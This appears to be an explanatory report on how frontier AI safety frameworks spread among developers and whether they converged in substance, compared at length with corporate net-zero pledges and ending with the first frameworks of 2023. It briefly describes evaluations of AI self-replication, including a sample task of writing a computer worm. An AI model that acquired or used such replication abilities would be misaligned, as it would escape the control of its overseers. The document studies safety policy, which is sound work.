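# How safety frameworks spread among AI developers and countries, and whether they converged in substance

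## What a safety framework is, and how policies spread between organisations

A frontier AI safety framework, or framework for short, is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Developers give these policies different titles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

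The first of these documents appeared in September 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The twelve included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates as well as the big American developers. In this report, a signatory is a company that has promised to publish a framework, and an adopter is one that has published it. By the end of 2025 a European Union code of practice and a Californian law also referred to frameworks.

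Many AI companies adopted safety frameworks within about two years. Before any of them did, sociologists and political scientists had spent decades studying why policies spread and whether they come to require the same things. They studied city governments, schools, tax codes and eco-labels, and most of their concepts also apply to safety frameworks.

### The parts of a framework

A safety framework is built around an if-then rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe an ideal form in which, if a measurable sign of risk reaches a set level, a measurable sign of protection must reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot meet that level pauses development or release. Few real frameworks match this form neatly. An invented company, Larkfield AI, can show how the parts work together.

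Larkfield chooses biological weapons as a risk domain, meaning a class of severe harm it will watch for. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A model crosses Larkfield's threshold if it gives someone with an undergraduate biology degree substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The company runs an evaluation to check whether a model has reached this threshold. Forty biology graduates plan a harmless laboratory procedure of similar difficulty, twenty with the model and twenty with only a search engine. Specialists then mark the plans without knowing who used the model. If the model group produces workable plans at twice the rate of the search-engine group, Larkfield treats the threshold as crossed.

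The required safeguard is then a filter on biological requests that has withstood two weeks of attacks by outside testers. Larkfield must also tighten security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the filter. The head of safety decides whether the evidence is good enough, and the chief executive cannot overrule a refusal. If the filter fails, Larkfield does not release the model.

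Suppose a second invented company, Tarn Systems, publishes a framework with the same headings. Its threshold is "severe uplift" in biology, and its evaluation is "appropriate testing". Management "may consider" delaying a release, and can relax the safeguards if a competitor has already released a comparable model. That last provision is a relative-risk clause, which makes a developer's safeguards or release decisions depend on what other developers have already released or what their models can do.

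Larkfield's and Tarn's frameworks have matching tables of contents. But if a model helps novices and its filter does not work, Larkfield has to hold the model back, while Tarn does not have to do anything in particular. This is ceremonial convergence, in which texts come to share headings, vocabulary and structure while what they require stays different or vague. Substantive convergence means that texts come to require the same actions under the same conditions.

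Tarn is only a slight exaggeration. In the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, most developers attached phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development, and several measured risk relative to competitors.

Even carefully drafted thresholds are hard to compare. The excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show that OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft gives its lowest risk rating to a model that offers only information already in public. Microsoft's baseline therefore rises as more useful information is published, while OpenAI's stays fixed. Two developers could test the same model and reach different verdicts, even though a table of which developers have a biological threshold would include both.

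### Why organisations come to look alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the standard sociological account of "why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices". They argued that once a set of organisations has become a recognisable field, rational people who try to change their organisations paradoxically make them more and more similar. They called this process institutional isomorphism and said it works in three ways.

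Coercive isomorphism stems from political influence and the need for legitimacy. An organisation conforms because a government, a funder or a large customer expects it to. Mimetic isomorphism is a response to uncertainty. When nobody knows what works, copying an organisation that seems successful takes little effort and is easy to defend. Normative isomorphism comes from professionals, who have similar training, meet at the same conferences and carry their idea of proper practice from one employer to the next.

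Candidates for all three mechanisms are easy to find in AI. Governments convened the Seoul summit, the science of testing models for catastrophic risk is young, and safety researchers move between a small number of employers. The theory is therefore plausible here, but it is also rather too easy to apply, because almost any industry has some candidate for each mechanism.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as departments, job titles and written policies, because the surrounding society regards them as rational and responsible. An organisation gains legitimacy and resources from these structures whether or not they improve its work, and looks negligent without them. For example, a company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not it enforces them, and commissions econometric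 analyses to reassure investors, even though nobody may read or believe them. Vocabulary matters a good deal in this account because outsiders tend to trust an organisation that describes itself in the approved terms.

Meyer and Rowan thought some organisations were more prone to this than others. Survival tends to depend on efficiency when customers can easily judge an organisation's output, but more on appearing legitimate when the technology is ambiguous and the output is hard to appraise, as in schools or research units. Safety frameworks seem closer to the second case because their intended output is the absence of a catastrophe, which customers cannot inspect.

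In their theory, powerful organisations also try to build their own procedures into society as general rules, as car makers did when they shaped the legal and public standards for a satisfactory car. Rivals then have to compete under rules that suit the incumbents. So when a law on frameworks resembles the early adopters' documents, the state may be coercing the companies, or it may have used a template that the companies wrote.

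Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied how civil service reform spread among American cities between 1880 and 1935. At first, a city's characteristics, such as the size of its immigrant population, were good predictors of whether it adopted the reform. Later they predicted very little. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early cities adopted the reform to solve a problem, while later ones adopted it because it had become part of what a proper city government had. Their conclusion about motives is a weak point, because something they did not measure might have influenced the later cities. Still, the pattern suggests that the first companies to adopt safety frameworks should be those whose own models were approaching dangerous abilities, and that later adopters should include companies whose models were nowhere near them.

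### Decoupling

Organisations that adopt structures for legitimacy have reason to keep them separate from daily work. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting gap decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not follow its policy. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy, but the activity has little to do with the goal.

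If Larkfield skipped the trial with the forty graduates, that would be policy–practice decoupling. It would have a means–ends problem if it ran the trial every time but the results were a poor guide to whether anyone could make a weapon. Bromley and Powell consider this second gap more common and more consequential today. They argue that it makes an organisation's internal structures more complex, keeps the organisation perpetually reforming itself, and diverts resources from its core goals. Perpetual reform may not indicate a means–ends problem in a safety framework, because a company that learns from experience will also revise its policy repeatedly.

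*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) argues that concrete, uniform and easily checked rules make organisations more likely to comply, but in some fields make compliance less likely to achieve the intended goal. Its example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for timber and fish, where outsiders can hardly see what producers do or trace its effects. Rigid rules secure compliance there, but they fit varied local conditions badly and discourage producers from using their own judgement about the goal. Consistent with this, some studies of such standards find benefits, while others find none or even a negative relation. Larkfield's two-week attack on its filter has the same weakness, because an auditor could verify it in an afternoon, yet it may be the wrong test for next year's model. Substantive convergence between frameworks would therefore not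 prove that anybody is safer.

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling (2024)* recommends that researchers on corporate responsibility shift from checking whether companies carry out their programmes to studying what the programmes do for society and the environment. Even checking whether AI developers carry out their safety frameworks is hard, because most of the relevant practice happens inside the companies.

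Neither kind of gap reveals a motive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some responses were intentional, while others emerged from uncoordinated local decisions.

### Diffusion, and the case against it

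Political scientists approached the subject by studying governments. Policy diffusion occurs when one adopter's choice changes the chance that others adopt. Gilardi notes in *Transnational diffusion* that scholars broadly agree on treating it as a consequence of interdependence. In *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) sorted the possible causes into four types and said what a researcher would have to show for each.

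In coercion, a powerful actor changes a weaker one's incentives or dominates the information and ideas available to it. Demonstrating coercion requires identifying the powerful actor, showing that it favoured the policy, and tracing how it exerted its influence. Competition works between equals, as when a country cuts a tax because a rival for the same investment has cut it, even if it would have preferred the old rate. Demonstrating competition requires evidence that adopters respond to their actual competitors, not just that they are exposed to a world market. For example, a developing country was much more likely to sign an investment treaty when its closest competitors for trade and investment had done so.

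Policies spread through learning when a government sees that a policy worked elsewhere and revises its beliefs, so measurable success should come before adoption. Simmons and colleagues add that learners can draw the wrong lesson, and that many of them watching a few leaders can all make the same poor choice. In emulation, governments adopt a policy without needing evidence that it worked, because experts they respect advocate it or because countries they regard as their peers have it. Many developing countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights without the means to carry them out, and their welfare spending did not rise, though Simmons and colleagues decline to call this bad faith.

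Coercion here is close to DiMaggio and Powell's coercive isomorphism, and emulation covers both their mimetic and normative kinds. Competition and learning are additions to their list. The categories overlap. In one of the studies that Simmons and colleagues introduce, rich countries that were shrinking their public sectors gave great weight to evidence that downsizing helped growth and discounted evidence that it did not, so the prevailing doctrine limited what they learned.

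Charles Shipan and Craig Volden (2008) distinguished between similar mechanisms by tracking anti-smoking laws in several hundred American cities over 25 years. Imitating larger neighbours had a short-lived effect, while learning from other cities' experience had a longer-lasting one. How soon others follow a leader may therefore help to distinguish these mechanisms.

Learning in the strict sense is difficult with safety frameworks, because no company can look up how many catastrophes a rival's framework prevented, the way a finance ministry can look up another country's growth rate after a reform. Companies can find out more modest things, such as whether an evaluation was affordable or caught a fault before release.

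All of this assumes that adopters influence one another, and perhaps they do not. Simmons and colleagues take independent choice as their null hypothesis. When prices change across the world, many governments face the same shock and may independently respond in the same way. AI developers likewise build similar models by similar methods and hear similar warnings from biologists and security specialists. Since some questions have few sensible answers, a risk manager at any developer might independently decide to test whether a model helps with biological weapons before releasing it, and to hold it back if it does.

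### Localisation

Policies also change as they spread. Amitav Acharya (2004) studied how Southeast Asian governments responded to security norms from outside the region. He found that local leaders adapted the idea of common security, which came out of Cold War Europe, to fit their habit of informal consultation and non-interference. They resisted proposals for intervention in a neighbour's affairs, which clashed with that habit. Localisation means reworking an imported norm to fit domestic institutions, language and priorities.

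Localisation can look like ceremonial adoption because both change the original text, but they differ in what the changes do. A Korean or Chinese company that replaces an American list of dangers with one its own regulator uses has localised the framework if it still ties each danger to a test and a consequence. If a company keeps the list but drops the consequences, its adoption is ceremonial.

### Two measures of convergence

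Policies can converge in one sense while diverging in another. Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill (2005) distinguished several types of convergence, two of which matter most here. In sigma convergence, the adopters' policies become more similar to each other, and in delta convergence, they become more similar to a model text.

Suppose three developers promise to repeat their evaluations every 2, 6 and 10 months, and a few years later revise the intervals to 9, 10 and 11 months. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, falls from about 3.3 months to 0.8. Simmons and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the mean to make different scales comparable. This ratio falls from 0.54 to 0.08, which is strong sigma convergence. But if the interval in the model text is 2 months, the developers have become more alike while moving away from it, because their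 average distance from it has doubled from 4 months to 8.

The result of either measure depends on what one counts. Larkfield and Tarn are identical if one counts headings, but far apart if one counts the situations in which each company must hold back a model. Delta convergence also requires someone to choose the model text, and the choice matters because a developer can move towards Anthropic's policy while moving away from a European code.

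### What each explanation predicts

Simmons and colleagues devised their tests for governments. The expectations below come from applying those tests to companies and their frameworks, and combining them with the sociologists' arguments. Emulation has two rows because copying a prestigious company should leave different evidence from listening to shared experts.

| Explanation | Timing of adoption | Wording | Follow-through |
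|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Bunched around a deadline; the companies most dependent on the government or customer go first | Follows the text of whoever applies the pressure, and adds little | Good where someone checks, poor once the pressure lifts |
| Competition | Soon after direct rivals move | Stresses what customers can compare; may include relative-risk clauses | Loosens when a rival loosens |
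| Learning | After evidence that earlier frameworks worked | Borrows selectively and gives reasons | Good; revisions cite results |
| Emulation of leaders | After prestigious companies adopt, whatever the results | Copies closely, arbitrary details included | Weak, especially among late adopters |
| Emulation through shared professionals | After a company hires or consults people from the same circle | Shares technical concepts with companies that are not its rivals | Depends on the power of those people inside the company |
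| Independent response | When the company's own models approach a dangerous ability | Different words for similar actions | Good, since the company wrote the policy for its own use |

Wording is probably the best guide to why companies adopted similar policies. Two companies might separately decide to test for biological risk, but they are unlikely to come up with the same odd phrase or unexplained number independently. Timing is less reliable, because a burst of publications before a summit fits both coercion and companies that already had a policy and wanted an audience for it. Follow-through is the weakest guide to causes because, as Crilly and colleagues found, the same pressure can produce honest effort in one firm and pretence in another. It is more useful for telling ceremonial from substantive convergence.

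Several rows can apply to the same company at different times. A developer might write its first framework because its staff were worried, revise it because a law required it to, and later weaken it because a rival had weakened its own.

### Why twenty companies are too few for a statistical test

Researchers usually choose between such explanations by running a regression on a large set of cases. Shipan and Volden had hundreds of cities, but the Seoul commitments have twenty signatories, and in a group that small even a doubling of the publication rate could be chance. For example, ten signatories might sell heavily to governments, and eight of them might publish a framework, against four of the other ten. If customers made no difference and twelve of the twenty published anyway, a gap at least that wide would still arise by chance about 17 times in 100, well above the conventional threshold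 of 5 in 100. The split would have to be nine against three to pass. This also tests only one explanation and doesn't allow for company size, home country or the strength of the models, all of which probably go together with government sales.

Comparing texts does not solve this problem. Twelve frameworks make 66 pairs, but each framework appears in eleven of them, so one unusual text distorts eleven comparisons. Standard tests assume that the cases are independent, but if policies spread between organisations, they are not. The signatories are also a selected group, since governments invited them and they agreed to sign.

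Researchers can still establish who published when, which phrases recur and where they first appeared, who advised whom, and what a company did when its framework became hard to keep. The same drafting error in two frameworks would be better evidence of copying than any correlation across twenty companies. Such evidence can explain one company's decision rather well, but researchers would have to repeat the work for each of the other nineteen.

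## 2015 to 2025: how corporate net-zero pledges spread, and what became of them

The first safety frameworks appeared in 2023, so companies have had little time to keep or break them. Corporate climate pledges have a longer record, and some of their deadlines have already passed. Like safety frameworks, they were mostly voluntary promises to limit a severe harm, and they spread among large companies within a few years.

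### From the Paris Agreement to a company template

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a goal of balancing human greenhouse gas emissions with removals from the atmosphere in the second half of this century. This balance is called net zero. In 2018 the UN's climate science panel concluded that holding warming to 1.5°C would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge in pledges to the four years that followed.

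The Paris goal applies to the world as a whole, so a company that wanted to adopt it had to decide which gases and which parts of its business to include, how fast to cut, and how much it could pay others to cut on its behalf. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a private standard-setter, publishes target-setting methods that contain standard answers to these questions, and it validates each company's target against them. By January 2026 more than 10,000 companies had validated targets, according to SBTi (2026).

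The UN's Race to Zero campaign recruits companies, cities and investors and sets minimum "starting line" criteria for their pledges. Hale (2023), a political scientist at Oxford, classes SBTi as a case of private actors writing rules that others, including governments, then adopt. He classes Race to Zero as orchestration, meaning that an international body steers companies towards its goals without the power to command them.

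Net Zero Tracker, a research consortium that includes Oxford Net Zero and the NewClimate Institute, counts pledges among roughly 2,000 of the world's largest listed companies. The table combines figures from Sustainable Investor's *“Significant Share” of Firms Lacking Emission Reduction Targets*, Straub and colleagues, and Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026*.

| Count | Companies with a net-zero or similar pledge | Increase since the previous count |
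|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 417 | |
| June 2022 | 702 | 285 |
| 2023 | 929 | 227 |
| 2024 | 1,144 | 215 |
| September 2025 | 1,245 | 101 |
| November 2026 | 1,246 | 1 |

Some of the apparent growth came from the Tracker's volunteers getting better at finding pledges, especially in languages other than English. But the number of pledges roughly tripled in under five years and then stopped growing, when about a third of the companies still had no pledge.

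### Why companies pledged

The best evidence on why pledges spread is their timing. *The net zero wave* (Green, Hale and Arceo, 2024) dated the pledges of states and large listed firms from 2015 to 2023 and found that both closely tracked the UN's mobilisation efforts. On average, firms pledged before countries did, so national law cannot be the whole explanation, although some firms may have anticipated it.

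They also found no significant difference between sectors in when firms pledged or how robust the pledges were. This counts against the idea that each company responded independently to its own circumstances. Cutting emissions is much harder for a steelmaker than for a software company, so one would expect them to pledge at different times. A shared outside event, such as a summit, fits the finding better.

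Host governments probably helped pledges spread. Britain hosted the 2021 UN climate summit, and at one point nearly half of the 5,200 companies in Race to Zero were British, according to IET's *Sixty companies from FTSE 100 commit to net zero by 2050*.

Investors mattered too, though their effect is harder to isolate. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) describe how major investors and initiatives like SBTi supported net-zero targets until these became a routine benchmark of corporate climate leadership. The firmest evidence on peer influence comes from research on social responsibility policies. Han followed 711 listed Korean firms over 12 years and found that a firm adopted these policies earlier when its competitors had done so. Net-zero pledges may well have spread in the same way, but rivals also tend to have the same investors and customers, whose influence could produce the same pattern.

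Companies also benefited just from announcing a target. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined firms that announced emissions targets for 2020. Share prices did not react significantly to the announcements. But media sentiment and rating agencies' environmental scores both improved, years before anyone could know whether the firms would meet their targets. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organisations gain legitimacy by adopting a structure.

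National conditions still seem to have affected whether companies made net-zero pledges. By 2025 nearly every large company in Japan and the UK had one, as did 84% of those in the European Union, compared with 52% in the United States and 23% in China. These places differ in law, investors and public opinion, so the percentages cannot show which of the three made the difference.

### What the pledges contained

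Two companies that both pledge net zero by 2050 can cause very different amounts of warming, because warming depends on total emissions over time. Suppose each emits 100 tonnes a year in 2025. If the first cuts steadily to zero by 2050, it emits 1,250 tonnes in total. If the second changes nothing until 2040 and then cuts steadily to zero by 2050, it emits 2,000 tonnes, 60% more. Only an interim target, such as one for 2030, would distinguish their pledges.

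Most companies did set interim targets. After the 2021 summit, Net Zero Tracker found them in 81% of corporate net-zero plans.

The pledges' coverage of emissions was much worse. Accountants divide a company's emissions into three scopes. For a car maker, scope 1 comes from fuel burned in its factories, scope 2 from generating the electricity it buys, and scope 3 from everything else, from making the steel to driving the cars. Scope 3 often exceeds 90% of the total. In an early survey by Climate Action 100+, an investor group, 43% of firms had some form of net-zero pledge, but only one in ten firms covered their most important scope 3 emissions, according to BusinessGreen's *Climate Action 100+: Nine out of 10 corporates exclude indirect emissions*.

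Offsets left another gap, because a company that buys one pays for an emissions cut or removal elsewhere and counts it as its own. Straub and colleagues found that almost a third of the companies in the Tracker's database allowed themselves to use carbon credits towards their targets, and that 60% of these set no conditions, such as a maximum share. Green and colleagues found that companies got better over time at setting interim targets and including scope 3 emissions, but made no progress on safeguards for offsetting.

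In 2022, 246 of 702 corporate targets (35%) met Race to Zero's minimum criteria, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Net Zero Tracker report finds major credibility gaps remain*. In 2025, only 90 of 1,245 (7%) did. The later test was stricter, so the drop does not show that companies' targets got worse. The 2022 test covered procedural steps such as publishing a plan and reporting annually. The later one also required targets to cover all greenhouse gases and the whole value chain, and companies to specify their use of carbon credits. The pass rate on this later test rose from 5% in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

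Straub and colleagues note that companies do relatively well on the procedural criteria and underperform on most of the substantive ones. Publishing an annual report is easier than taking responsibility for emissions from the petrol that customers burn. In the terms used for safety frameworks, the pledges converged a good deal ceremonially but little in substance.

### What happened when targets fell due

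Net-zero pledges for 2050 cannot be judged yet, but many companies had earlier, more modest emissions targets that ended in 2020. Jiang and colleagues took these from CDP, the largest database of corporate climate disclosures. They kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions, which left 1,041 firms.

Of these, 633 (61%) met their target and 88 (9%) reported missing it. The remaining 320 (31%) never disclosed an outcome, and their targets disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention the target for that year. Finnair had instead set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

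Some firms replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, so a target's disappearance did not always hide a failure. For the absolute targets that disappeared, the researchers could calculate the outcome from the firms' own disclosed emissions, and 63% would have been missed. If the same rate held for all 320 cases, about 290 of the 1,041 firms (28%) missed their targets, roughly three times the share that reported missing them.

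The failures drew little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures. Firms that failed suffered no significant fall in share price, media sentiment or environmental scores compared with firms that succeeded, and shareholders did not file more environmental proposals.

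FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. Both admitted in their reports that they had missed their targets, and both got headlines about it. In the days around those articles, their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the firms penalized are the ones that admit missing their targets.

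Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets less often, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Firms under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it, or firms elsewhere may be reporting successes that closer checking would not confirm. If the second explanation is right, disclosure law is working as intended, but the study cannot establish which one is.

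### The SBTi removes lapsed commitments

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) gave companies 24 months to submit a science-based target after announcing that they would set one. It used to quietly remove companies that missed the deadline, but under a policy introduced in January 2023 it began publicly marking them as "Commitment Removed". In March 2024 it removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble, as reported in edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*.

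The companies had failed to submit a long-term target for checking, which is different from failing to cut emissions, and nearly 60% of them still had near-term targets. Many news stories were therefore too harsh in treating the removals as a mass retreat. Microsoft insisted in *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that its goals had not changed. According to The Invading Sea, about half of the companies that answered an SBTi survey named the complexity of scope 3 as a main obstacle.

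Still, this was one of the few times an outside body publicly recorded a lapse, which it could do because it had set a deadline and kept a list. It could not force anyone to submit a target, and a company that did not mind the label could carry on as before.

### The banks leave

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN's environment programme. Its members promised to align their lending and investment with net zero by 2050, and at its peak it had nearly 150 banks with more than 40% of global banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

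Banks started leaving the alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The departures began in the United States and spread to Canada and beyond (ESG Dive, 2025), and HSBC and Barclays eventually left too. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) notes that the alliance issued guidance in April 2025 that gave banks more flexibility. But on 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its members had voted to end it, leaving only its guidance online.

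A sister group for asset managers survived by giving up its main demand, that members commit to net zero by 2050. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. It dropped the demand that October, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

The banks seem to have been coerced into leaving. No new evidence about the climate had made the pledges seem mistaken, but membership had become legally and politically riskier. It is hard to say how much fear of lawsuits contributed, because the same election also made oil and gas lending look more attractive.

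Banks that left the alliance did not always drop their pledges. Wells Fargo abandoned its 2030 and 2050 targets, while the other five major American banks kept theirs at first, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. By October 2026, however, leading banks were scaling back their net-zero commitments and in some cases withdrawing them, according to Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026).

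### The case that the pledges did some good

Most companies did not follow the banks. Between 2024 and 2025, during the political backlash, the number of large American companies with a net-zero pledge rose from 279 to 304. Straub and colleagues also cite a review by the accountancy firm PwC, in which nearly 85% of companies had kept or strengthened their targets and two-thirds were on track. Of the firms with 2020 targets, 61% met them, and these firms cut their emissions more than the firms that failed.

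Scrutiny seems to have helped. Firms that attracted more media coverage on greenhouse gases met their targets more often, and fewer of their targets disappeared. Straub and colleagues considered weak targets a bigger problem among organisations with net-zero pledges outside Race to Zero than among those in it.

None of this shows that pledges or outside checks caused the cuts. A well-run company with cheap ways to reduce emissions is more likely to set a target, seek validation and succeed, and it might have cut emissions just as much without a target or validation. Validation also doesn't guarantee that a target is sound. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* complains that companies get credit for ambitious-sounding targets full of loopholes, including many that SBTi or similar bodies had validated.

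Researchers also disagree about what counts as backtracking. In *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024), Net Zero Tracker argued that companies were mostly withdrawing vague claims to be carbon neutral, which is an improvement. Recent changes in the food industry fit both views. In the first half of 2025, the 30 largest food and agriculture companies dropped ten targets due before 2030 and added none, while they added fifteen targets for 2050 and removed three. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a move towards realistic goals. But most of the managers who set 2050 targets will have retired before anyone can check whether their companies met them.

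The Tracker's 2026 review of the world's 50 largest listed companies suggested that more were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Those that weakened or dropped targets often kept the net-zero pledge itself but loosened a milestone or reworded a commitment as an aspiration.

### Tests for safety frameworks, and the limits of the comparison

Climate pledges could be checked when they included commitments with early deadlines. The closest equivalent in a safety framework is a commitment with a set time, such as running evaluations every six months or publishing the results before release. A framework that only describes what the developer will do about some future, very dangerous model is more like a pledge to reach net zero by 2050 with nothing due sooner.

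SBTi checked whether a company's target was well designed, which is separate from checking whether the company met it. For a safety framework, one should likewise ask both who outside the company judges the thresholds and who judges whether a model has crossed them.

The penalty for a lapse also matters, as does whether a company can avoid it by keeping quiet. The most common alternative to meeting a 2020 target was to quietly drop it, so anyone assessing a safety framework should compare each version with the previous one and look for missing promises. AI developers also loosened some of their commitments in 2025 and 2026.

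Joint commitments among competitors, like the banks', may be especially vulnerable to a change of government, because hostile politicians can attack them on antitrust grounds. Writing a promise into law offers some protection, but the European Union has weakened or delayed its own laws on corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence.

The comparison has a serious limit because emissions have a common unit and catastrophic risk from AI does not. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so researchers can add up companies' emissions, compare them, and work out from disclosed data that a firm missed a target it had stopped mentioning. NewClimate Institute's *Transition-specific alignment targets* does point out that a company's scope 3 figures may not be comparable from one year to the next. But nobody can add one AI developer's biological risk to another's cyber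 risk, or calculate from published data how far a safeguard reduced either.

The duties also take effect differently. A climate target for 2020 falls due in 2020 whatever the company does, but a capability threshold matters only once a model crosses it, and the developer usually decides whether that has happened. A developer could therefore go years without visibly breaking its framework, either because its models were safe or because it never checked them thoroughly enough.

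Finally, climate damage accumulates from many sources, so if 61% of companies meet their targets, the world gets a fair part of the benefit. But a single AI developer's failure could cause the catastrophe that the frameworks are meant to prevent, so a 61% success rate would be alarming.

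## 2023 to May 2024: the first three frameworks

In 2023, AI developers had no goal already agreed by governments that they could adapt, unlike companies that pledged net zero. A small research group worked out what a safety framework should contain, and Anthropic published the first one that September, the same month that the British government asked companies for their safety policies.

### Where the template came from

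The research group was METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. It tested whether language models could acquire resources and copy themselves to new machines. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five things a policy should cover: the dangerous abilities that a developer's current protections could not handle, the protections themselves, tests that give early warning, the response if a model crosses a limit, and ways for outsiders to check that the developer is keeping its commitments. The response had to include being ready to pause development.

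Anthropic had published its policy a week earlier, on 19 September, but credited ARC Evals with originating the idea. METR in turn credited Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, with much of the content, and Holden Karnofsky with help on the framing. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he had spent much of the past few months helping to get such policies adopted, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. So the template came from a small group with close professional and personal ties, like the professional networks that DiMaggio and Powell thought spread practices between organisations. METR later advised other developers too.

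### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a degree of danger with the precautions it required. ASL-1 covered clearly harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add significant risk, and Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at this level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

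The replication test was unusually concrete. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to unprotected computers, and aimed for tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. The model got ten tries at each task, with about $1,000 of computing per try, and passed if it succeeded once. Passing half the tasks met the threshold. The rule was cautious because a model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass a task about 65% of the time. Anthropic had no comparable numbers for biological weapons and was still working out the threats with outside experts.

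A model could also overshoot a threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test the model at 99 units, find nothing, and test again at 396. Training could then continue while staff ran the tests, without the model reaching 600.

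Anthropic promised to pause training if a model triggered a test before the next level's security was ready. If a model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

METR had suggested letting a developer carry on if its rivals raced ahead, provided it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger and told its employees, board and government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic made a narrower exception. It envisaged loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. It also refused to count other companies' models when it measured risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom", whereas a relative-risk clause would take those models into account.

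### Bletchley and "Emerging processes"

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with governments, companies and researchers attending, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Before the summit, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six that did so on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's web page of replies also included Inflection, a smaller American developer.

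On the same day, the government published a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which covered the nine areas it had asked about. Companies had already made promises on six of these at the White House in July. "Responsible capability scaling" was one of the new areas, and the guide listed it first. The government suggested that developers set thresholds specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had crossed them, commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. It also suggested that developers inform governments when a model crossed a threshold.

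The request put only weak pressure on companies. The government called its guide a "potential menu" and said it was not mandating any combination of policies. A company could answer without having a framework, and most did. Of the seven, only Anthropic had published one. OpenAI described a framework still in development, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023).

Companies also influenced the government. The government's guide drew partly on what some developers were already doing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British request, urged all frontier developers to adopt such policies. But Anthropic had also cited emerging British, European and American policy proposals as an influence on its own text.

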